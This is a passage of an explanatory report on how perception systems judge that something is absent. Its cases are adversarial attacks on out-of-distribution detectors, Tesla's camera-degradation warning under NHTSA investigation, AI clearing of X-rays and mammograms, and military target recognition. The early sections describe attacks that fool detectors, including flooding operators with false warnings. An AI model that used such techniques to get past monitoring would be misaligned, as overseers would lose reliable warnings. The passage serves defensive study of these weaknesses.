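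Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues then attacked many detectors and defences, including ALOE, with changes of up to 8/255 (*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, 2022). The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
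| Vision transformer, maximum softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The score that did best on ordinary data had an AUROC of zero when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. It ranked practically every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. A score's result without an attacker therefore doesn't predict how it will do against one.

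ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, learns to separate familiar images from real and artificially generated unfamiliar ones. During training, an attack alters the real images. ATD's AUROC under attack is 0.693, far better than the other methods', but it still puts about three in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

Some earlier defences had looked stronger than they were because their developers attacked the classifier and not the detection score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that one of these defences had an AUROC of 0.813 under an attack on its classifier and 0.544 under an attack on its score. *HALO* (2025) describes a small artificial problem that a network could in principle solve perfectly. Training the network to classify altered familiar data correctly was not enough to protect detection, and it also had to be trained on altered outliers.

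Later results also show partial defence. *RODEO* (2025), another method that trains on outliers, averaged 83.7% on unaltered images and 63.5% under attack, while a comparison method fell from 86.5% to 0.3%.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. The defence scores 25 copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the median. It then gives a bonus to familiar-looking images whose scores vary little, since scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more.

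On CIFAR-10, disguising unfamiliar images with changes of up to 8/255 reduced the AUROC of maximum softmax to 0.038. With the defence it was 0.527, and the best version of the defence, which used a different score, reached 0.588. Against changes of up to 2/255, the best version reached 0.810. On CIFAR-100, the best version reached only 0.447 against the larger changes, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

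In these comparisons the attack targeted the original score and did not account for the noise or the bonus. Stoica and colleagues treat adaptive attacks separately. Given Carlini and Wagner's results, it would be unwise to expect 0.588 against an attacker who targets the whole defence.

### Certified detection

A certificate avoids this contest between attacks and defences because it covers every change up to a given size, including attacks that nobody has thought of. For an unfamiliar image $x$, it is a number $u$ such that

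$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{confidence}(x') \le u$$

If the system accepts images with a confidence above 0.5 and $u$ is 0.3, no change of at most $\epsilon$ per colour value can make the system accept $x$.

According to *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), earlier guarantees applied mainly to inputs very far from the training data. Its method gives certificates for unfamiliar images closer to the familiar ones, including images from datasets the network had not trained on. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images, with little loss of accuracy. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certificates to standard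 out-of-distribution scores by adding noise to an image and removing it with a diffusion model.

These certificates cover only small changes to the pixels of a particular image, even when they reduce accuracy only slightly. They could apply to a photograph of a llama with faint digital noise, but not to one of a llama under a tarpaulin. They are also useful only if the system recognises the unaltered image as unfamiliar, and the ordinary experiments showed that it often doesn't.

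### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on how much an attacker can change an input. In their setting, a learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about $h$ then replaces any number of the $n$ test inputs with anything. The learner receives the whole test batch without labels and decides which inputs to classify.

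The learner looks for a second classifier from the same family that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on much of the batch. Suppose the batch contains many photographs of people under foil blankets, which $h$ labels "nobody". Another classifier may fit the training photographs equally well and label these photographs "person". The learner can't tell from the training data which is right, so it refuses the inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on remaining inputs that make up more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the full batch.

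The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to the family. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, because $h$ labels them all correctly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, the correct rule would be a second classifier that disagreed with $h$ too often, and the learner could not have stopped. The learner never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs from the same source.

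With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original, unaltered batch that it would refuse are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the measure of flexibility in the earlier impossibility theorems. With $d = 10$ and a million examples of each kind, $\epsilon^*$ is about 2%. With $d$ at one million, which is modest for a modern neural network, getting it down to 10% would take nearly seven billion labelled photographs and as many test photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better.

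The theorems of Fang and colleagues concern detectors that learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone, so this result doesn't contradict them. Here the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before answering, and it only has to avoid wrong answers. It may answer on unfamiliar inputs if all the plausible rules give the same answer. Seeing the whole batch also exposes attacks that can't be detected from a single input. One misread letter looks ordinary, but 3,000 near-copies form a suspicious cluster. In the experiment with letters, a simplified version of the method rejected mostly the copies, while SelectiveNet, which judged each letter alone, accepted most of them.

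This guarantee comes with a lower answer rate. The learner can refuse up to $\epsilon^*$ plus the share of the batch that the attacker changed. If $\epsilon^*$ is 2% and the attacker replaces 40% of the photographs, the learner may refuse up to 42%. If every test photograph differs from anything in training, it may refuse them all. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states more generally that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the structure of the change or permission not to act in some cases.

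*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) made the approach more efficient, but it still requires the correct label to depend on the input in the same way in training and in use. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that no meaningful learning is possible against an adversary without some link between training and test labels. The people in the kitchen break the assumption of a fixed relationship between input and label, because the photograph alone doesn't determine the correct label.

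Relaxing this assumption even slightly limits what a learner can guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule may be wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of needless refusals both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta = 2\%$, this bound is 5%.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A search team often can't wait for a complete batch. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary input. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but the learner is never told which inputs were inserted.

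If the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, it can make very few mistakes and very few needless abstentions. For $d = 10$ and a stream of a million inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' bound allows at most about 480 mistakes and an average of no more than two needless abstentions. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, both numbers can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$ for a stream of $T$ inputs, or about 3,200 each in this example, up to a constant factor. Fewer mistakes would mean more needless abstentions, and the paper proves that no learner can improve on this trade-off in general, apart from constant factors.

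The learner must receive the correct label afterwards, at least for the inputs it answers. This requirement is reasonable in the paper's example, where a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and soon receives the answer. But a system that reports an empty yard receives the correct label only if someone goes there to check.

### Forcing a system to abstain

Neither guarantee penalizes the system for refusing the adversary's own inputs. If the system has human operators, an adversary could attack it precisely to cause those refusals. The table of attacks on OOD scores shows that this is technically feasible. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only the familiar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.995 to 0.136, so the altered images mostly ranked as stranger than the unfamiliar ones.

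None of these experiments measured whether operators would begin to ignore the warnings, but they might if an opponent made justified warnings rare. Suppose a system handles 1,000 photographs a day, 20 of them unfamiliar, and flags 18 of those along with 49 familiar ones. About 27% of its warnings are justified. If an opponent forces 500 more warnings on familiar photographs, the share falls to 3%. Operators who respond by making the system less sensitive will also receive fewer of the justified warnings.

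An opponent can do something similar without touching the software by spreading tarpaulins over hundreds of empty yards. A system with a good sensor model will correctly report each covered area as unobserved, but someone will still have to check under every tarpaulin.

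## Systems in use: driver assistance and medical imaging

A perception system can fail without warning even when no one is trying to deceive it. Tesla's driver-assistance software includes a program that should report gaps in sensor coverage by alerting the driver when the cameras can no longer record the road properly. Some radiology software goes further and reports that an X-ray is normal without a radiologist looking at it.

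### A warning for blinded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone and developed a "degradation detection system", which it installed by software update. This account comes from *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

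Radar works in fog, dust and low sun. Without it, a car whose cameras are blinded has no way to find a stopped lorry far ahead. If glare hides the lorry, the object detector can return the same empty result as it would on a clear road. But glare and fog, like a covered lens, usually leave a visible trace in the image, so they are in principle among the easier limits of coverage to detect.

### What the regulator found

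NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In the worst, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. At first the agency asked whether FSD could detect and respond to things in poor visibility (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). By March 2026 it had defined the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver appropriately.

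On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, again with a missing or late warning. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

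A late warning may be no more useful than no warning. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres per second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. If the driver takes 3 seconds to react, it must come at least 5.1 seconds before.

The object detector and the degradation detector both use the cameras, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A degradation warning that works on 99% of foggy drives could still fail on most of the drives in which the object detector loses the vehicle ahead, which are the drives Tesla built the warning for.

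### Tesla's position

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even if it had prevented all three, six would remain. The regulator is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

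In April 2025 the company also announced a more direct remedy, telling investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. But better processing can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, and a remedy for glare may not work in fog or dust.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed at the time, and that ordinary radar added so much noise that the combination was less safe. A second sensor can make a system worse if the software often trusts it when it is wrong. But his argument depends on how well the cameras are working, and it is weakest when they are dazzled.

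Tesla's broader case rests on crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures for North America, where cars with FSD engaged travel 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions and the average US driver travels about 699,000. A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Those cars had a major collision about every 2.1 million miles, which reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

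Tesla's figures are averages over all conditions. Suppose FSD has one major collision per 5.4 million miles overall, and 1% of its miles are in blinding glare or thick fog. If it had a major collision every 200,000 miles in those conditions and every 7.3 million miles elsewhere, the average would be the same. The figures could therefore be right even if the regulator's concern is justified.

### What nine crashes cannot show

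To judge the warning, an investigator needs to know how often the cameras were impaired and how often the driver received a timely alert. Crash records contain neither number, because they omit drivers who heard the alert and braked in time, as well as drivers who received no alert but were on an empty road. If one failed warning in 100 ends in a crash, nine crashes imply about 900 failures. If one in 10,000 does, they imply about 90,000. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the warning worked.

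The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported seven of the nine crashes under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, and it also supplied the other two. The agency therefore depends heavily on Tesla to find the cases. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until seven months later.

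NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. It asked for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the warning program, along with their thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training and test data. It also asked how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, how long the system takes to detect an obscured view and then to issue an alert, and whether there are any conditions that the system cannot recognise. Complete answers would come close to the sensor model that a report of absence requires.

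Several questions concern false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asked what studies supported the change. It also asked how much Tesla had increased missed detections by reducing unnecessary braking in poor visibility. If the cameras are badly impaired during one minute in 1,000, and the program detects 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, about 91% of its warnings are false. A company might reasonably soften such a warning, but drivers would then be more likely to overlook the justified ones.

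The letter also asks for documents and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch dangers that cameras miss. The inference is plausible, but the title alone doesn't show what the tests found.

### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false alarms. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to October and lists no outcome for the engineering analysis. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

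Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold material that included its internal analysis of FSD's effectiveness, arguing that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. In December 2025 Tesla also requested confidentiality for its data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 for data on another eight. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised the same problem with redacted federal crash records. Those three crashes involved either FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system, so they can't simply be added to the nine.

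Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 on 21 November, with a claimed 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). If an intervention means the driver took over, the figure leaves out failures that the driver didn't notice in time. The release also makes driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, which could make a late warning more dangerous.

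As Digital Trends points out, a high completion rate for a software update shows only that the cars received it, so even a complete recall wouldn't show whether a new warning works. After Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened another inquiry because some cars had crashed after receiving the remedy.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software that reports normal chest X-rays uses a form of selective prediction in which the only permitted answer is "normal". It scores each image for abnormality. If the score is below a threshold, it reports the image as normal; otherwise it passes the image to a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which works this way.

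Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on stored chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023). Three specialist chest radiologists had decided which X-rays were abnormal, counting even minor findings.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports "normal" | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Software passes to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
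| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The software left 99.1% of the abnormal images uncleared. This share, which radiologists call the sensitivity, is the detection probability under the test conditions. But 10 of the 130 images it cleared were abnormal, or about one in 13. The result looks better for severe cases, since the software cleared only one of the 617 images with critical findings. The answer rate was low, at 8.5% of all images.

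The hospitals' original reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones, so the software compares well with ordinary practice. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because radiologists may have left out harmless scars they judged irrelevant, while the software only had to pass the image on.

A later study by the same group, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), treated harmless findings as normal and tested a different program at several thresholds. Of 1,961 images, 1,231 showed important findings. The last two columns follow from the published sensitivities and counts.

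| Sensitivity | Normal images cleared | Important findings missed | Share of cleared images with an important finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | about 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | about 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering the program's sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% would double the number of misses and clear only 41 more normal images. The researchers also lowered it to 87.2%, the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports. The program and the reports then missed similar numbers of findings, but 27 of the program's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. Sensitivity counts every miss equally, so two readers with the same sensitivity can pose different risks to patients.

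### The same sensitivity at different disease rates

The share of abnormal images among those that ChestLink cleared is high largely because 72% of the X-rays in these hospitals were abnormal. Suppose a program flags 99% of abnormal images and clears 40% of normal ones. Bayes' rule gives the following results for 10,000 patients.

| Share of patients with an abnormality | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared | Chance that a cleared image is abnormal |
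|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 | 70 | 1 in 18 |
| 30% | 2,800 | 30 | 1 in 94 |
| 5% | 3,800 | 5 | 1 in 761 |
| 0.6% | 3,976 | 0.6 | 1 in 6,628 |

In every row, the program divides the odds of an abnormality by $0.40/0.01$, or 40. In the last row, though, most of the reassurance comes from the low initial risk, since a patient picked at random would have only a 1 in 167 chance of an abnormality. The same product could therefore be acceptable for screening healthy people but too risky in an emergency department.

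### Clearing mammograms

In *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms on cancer detection and radiologist workload*, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) simulated a Swedish breast screening programme in which no radiologist would read the mammograms that software scored lowest. When the software cleared the lowest 60%, it missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. At 70% it missed 0.3% of them, and at 80% it missed 2.6%.

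*An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Danish simulation, based on 114,421 screening examinations. Software scored each examination from 0 to 10, cleared those below 5, and recalled women with the very highest scores directly. Radiologists read only the rest, which cut their reading workload by 62.6%. The combined system found 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with 791 for radiologists alone, and recalled fewer healthy women.

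The 1,118 cancers include 327 "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed after a negative screening result but before the next round. The radiologists' sensitivity was 70.8% with these included. Without them, it would have appeared to be 100%, because the only known cancers would have been those the radiologists found.

Neither simulation shows how radiologists would behave if they saw only the more suspicious images, and no woman in either one received an all-clear from software alone. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI as an aid and doesn't test letting software clear mammograms on its own.

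### Performance at a new hospital

A threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, applied a commercial program to a UK regional screening programme. With the threshold fixed in advance, the program would have recalled 48.3% of the women. Setting a new threshold on local data cut this to 13.0%, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

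The program's recall rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The women being screened were much the same, but the machines now processed the images differently. The scores rose, which caused false alarms that staff would soon have noticed. If the scores had fallen instead, the program would have missed more cancers, and the first visible sign might have been a lighter workload for staff.

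Chest X-ray classifiers can also perform worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on images from two hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A network could also identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Because pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The pneumonia classifier may therefore have scored well partly by recognising the hospital.

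When a program clears images as normal, a small drop in its sensitivity can greatly increase the fraction of cleared images that are abnormal. If sensitivity falls from 99% to 96% in a hospital where 30% of images are abnormal, that fraction rises from about 1% to 4%.

### What makes an absence checkable

Radiology can detect such changes because it has advantages most other settings lack. Staff position the patient in a standard way and repeat poor exposures, so the sensor coverage is nearly the same each time. A screening programme invites people of a known age at fixed intervals, which keeps the disease rate fairly stable and provides a well-founded prior for Bayes' rule. Missed disease also tends to be found later, through symptoms, a scan or the next round of screening, and the hospital can then re-examine the image the software cleared.

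These advantages are only partial, because dense breast tissue can hide a tumour and the heart can hide a growth in the lung. The Danish chest studies tested whether the software read the image correctly by comparing it with what radiologists could find on the X-rays, so they counted a growth that left no visible trace as normal. Only later follow-up can show whether the patient was free of disease, and some patients move away or die of something else before a missed disease is found.

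A hospital needs many cases to check a system's miss rate locally, even with good follow-up. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ abnormal cases is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 299. The hospital therefore needs about 300 abnormal cases without a miss before it can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. In a screening programme with seven cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 43,000 examinations, and a major change to the machines could require repeating the check.

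By the same arithmetic, showing that Tesla's warning misses fewer than 1% of impaired views would take about 300 episodes of impaired vision, chosen without regard to whether the warning sounded or the car crashed. Tesla could look for such episodes by selecting drives based on weather records and the sun's position, then having people judge the camera footage. It could also fit radar to some cars and count the vehicles that the cameras missed. The nine crashes in the regulator's file cannot replace such a sample, because they entered the file only after something had gone wrong.

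## Military target recognition and claims that nobody is present

Armed forces use object detectors to search drone, satellite and radar images for vehicles, missiles and other targets, a task engineers call automatic target recognition. An army may never find out what its software overlooked, whereas a hospital often discovers a missed tumour when the patient develops symptoms.

### The 2021 Air Force test

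In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but rated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

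Taken literally, these figures mean that the program's confidence implied about 10 errors in 100 answers, but it made 75. If a refusal is counted as a tenth as bad as an error, a confidence of 90% is just high enough to answer under Chow's rule, so the reject option would have given little protection.

The evidence is one official's spoken remark, not a published evaluation. Defense One's account doesn't give the number of images or explain whether "right" accounts for missiles the program overlooked. The sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles changed together, so the result can't be attributed to the angle alone. Air Force Times, retelling the story in 2026, wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original account describes an experiment.

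### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse images automatically. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and proposes targets. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

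These figures don't measure how often Maven misses an object altogether, because they also count misidentifications, such as calling a lorry a tank, as errors. But suppose they were detection probabilities for objects in plain view, with a 30% prior chance that an object is there and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An empty result would lower that chance to 6.7% if it came from the analysts and 15.3% if it came from Maven. In bad weather, an empty result from Maven would leave the chance at 24% or more, so it would provide very little evidence of absence.

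Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said in a Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because of camouflage. The article presents the Maven figures as confirmation, but those figures describe how weather and visibility affect a different system. Matviyuk's estimate is a practitioner's impression, though his company would benefit from reporting a higher one.

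### Open-set tests on vehicles

Many published experiments on target recognition use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into an image and works at night and through cloud. The standard test set, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of military vehicle.

In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues trained a network on seven of the types and held back three as unknowns. For each known type, the network learns a "reciprocal point" in its feature space, which represents everything that is not that type. Training pushes images of the type away from its point. A new image gets the label of the type whose reciprocal point is furthest away. If that distance is below a limit, the image is labelled "unknown" instead. With a limit of 3, for example,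 an image at distances of 5, 2 and 1 from three points gets the first type's label, while an image at distances of 2, 1.5 and 1 is labelled "unknown".

This method had the best accuracy, 89.0%, compared with 73.7% for OpenMax. The ten types have 2,425 test images, 587 of them from the three unknown types. If the test used all of these images, a program that recognised every known vehicle and never answered "unknown" would score 75.8%, higher than OpenMax. The best method would have made about 267 errors, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many of these were unknown vehicles labelled as known ones. If all of them were, the method mislabelled nearly half of the unknowns.

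The test is also only slightly open, at 9% on the measure of Scheirer and colleagues, who expected real tasks to be far more open.

The US Army Research Laboratory took part in a similar test with ordinary and thermal cameras, reported in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022). The test used eight types of civilian and military vehicle, five known to the network and three unknown. The network first picks the most likely known type. A second classifier, trained only to answer yes or no for that type, then accepts or rejects the choice.

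At 1,000 metres, this method separated known from unknown vehicles in ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.986. At 3,000 metres, where a vehicle fills about a ninth as many pixels, the AUROC fell to 0.920. In thermal images it fell from 0.963 to 0.875. The results at the longer range also varied a lot depending on which vehicles were unknown.

Safaei and colleagues cut each vehicle out of its photograph using bounding boxes supplied with the data. Their test can't measure unknown recall because the vehicles have already been found before it begins.

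### From grassland to woodland

MSTAR is also far from the conditions of an actual search. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSTAR's vehicles stand in the centre of the image on flat grass, and that current methods identify nearly 99% of them correctly. More than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table gives the best result of any method in each test. The detection score is average precision, which requires both a well-placed box and the right vehicle type.

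| Change between training and testing | Classification accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 37.2% |
| From a shallow viewing angle (15°) to steeper ones | 43.1% | 33.5% |
| From 15° to 60° only | 21.3% | 9.9% |
| From one side of the vehicle to the others | 29.0% | 28.7% |

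All 40 vehicle types appear in both training and testing, so these failures involve familiar types. The 60° row resembles Simpson's account, in which the view also changed from oblique to steep. The similar percentages are probably a coincidence, given the different sensors and targets, but the published result makes it more believable that a change of angle could cause such a large drop in performance.

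The scores in the column come from more than one method. The network that scored 96.4% under unchanged conditions scored 19.5% in the new scenes, where a different network did best. A developer who chose a system by its score on familiar scenes would therefore have chosen one of the weaker ones for the city and the woods.

### Whether unfamiliarity predicts errors

A system could withstand such changes if it recognised inputs it could not handle. Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested this idea in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025). Real radar images of enemy vehicles are scarce, so they trained their networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types from the MSTAR dataset. Networks trained on clean simulations correctly classified only 11–26% of a set of real images. Adding heavy random noise to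 the training images raised this to 73–92%, although the researchers had chosen the noise level using those same real images.

The test for unfamiliarity compared each new image with the training images in the network's feature space. It flagged the image as out-of-distribution if its nearest neighbour was further away than a threshold that passes 99% of the training images. It flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise.

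For vehicles, the flags were a poor guide to accuracy. Depending on the network, 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images were flagged as unfamiliar, though the networks classified them well. Only 16% to 32% of the real images taken from similar angles were flagged, though the networks made more errors on them. On a third set of 114 real images taken from a steeper angle, the network with the most flags, about 96%, was also the most accurate.

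Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection can't replace a measure of performance. If the software abstained on every image flagged as unfamiliar, it would discard many correct answers on the clean simulations and still answer on most of the real images. Flagging can stop the software from labelling a teapot as a tank, but it doesn't show whether the software can recognise a tank from a new angle.

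### Why "no civilians" is a harder claim

When a system reports a vehicle, it draws a box around it in the image, and an analyst can look there and agree or disagree. A report of "no civilians" is false if the system overlooked even one person anywhere in the area, and it gives the analyst no particular place to check.

A larger group is easier to detect only if the detector can miss some members without missing the others. If a detector finds each of eight visible people with a probability of 0.6, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all eight is $0.4^8$, or about one in 1,500. If all eight are in one cellar, the camera records none of them and the detector is certain to miss them all.

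People are more likely to shelter in cellars during war. In the earlier district, where half the people were indoors, an empty result lowered the chance that someone was on a plot from 30% to 19%. If shelling drives nine in ten of them indoors, the same result lowers it only to 28%. Using a peacetime estimate of the share of people who are hidden would then make the detector's empty results look much more informative than they are.

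Both civilians and fighters take cover. An army looking for hidden fighters will be most interested in buildings, woods and places under netting, where its sensors are least able to rule out civilians. The evidence that no civilians are present is therefore weakest in many of the places where commanders need it most. Adversaries can also adapt to the software, so even a well-measured miss rate may become out of date.

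"Civilian" describes a person's status rather than their appearance, so a detector might find everyone in a yard and still return "no civilians" because it classified them all as fighters. A classifier whose only classes are "civilian" and "fighter" has no output for doubt. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so people the software can't classify shouldn't be left out of the civilian count.

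Misses are also hard to confirm. After a strike, the building may have collapsed or be in enemy territory, and if there is no strike, nobody may ever visit it. Investigators are more likely to hear of a miss when survivors or journalists report deaths, so their cases, like the Tesla crashes, are not a random sample. Investigations also require staff. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the US defence secretary in early 2026 cut the team assessing civilian casualties at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one.

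### When the records are wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The site had once been part of a naval compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the site's changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. On this account, a better image recogniser would have made no difference unless its findings reached the database. Press reports say that the US military used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, to propose and rank targets in the campaign, but they don't establish that either system selected the school. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether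 either had, and former military officials told Semafor that outdated data supplied by people was to blame.

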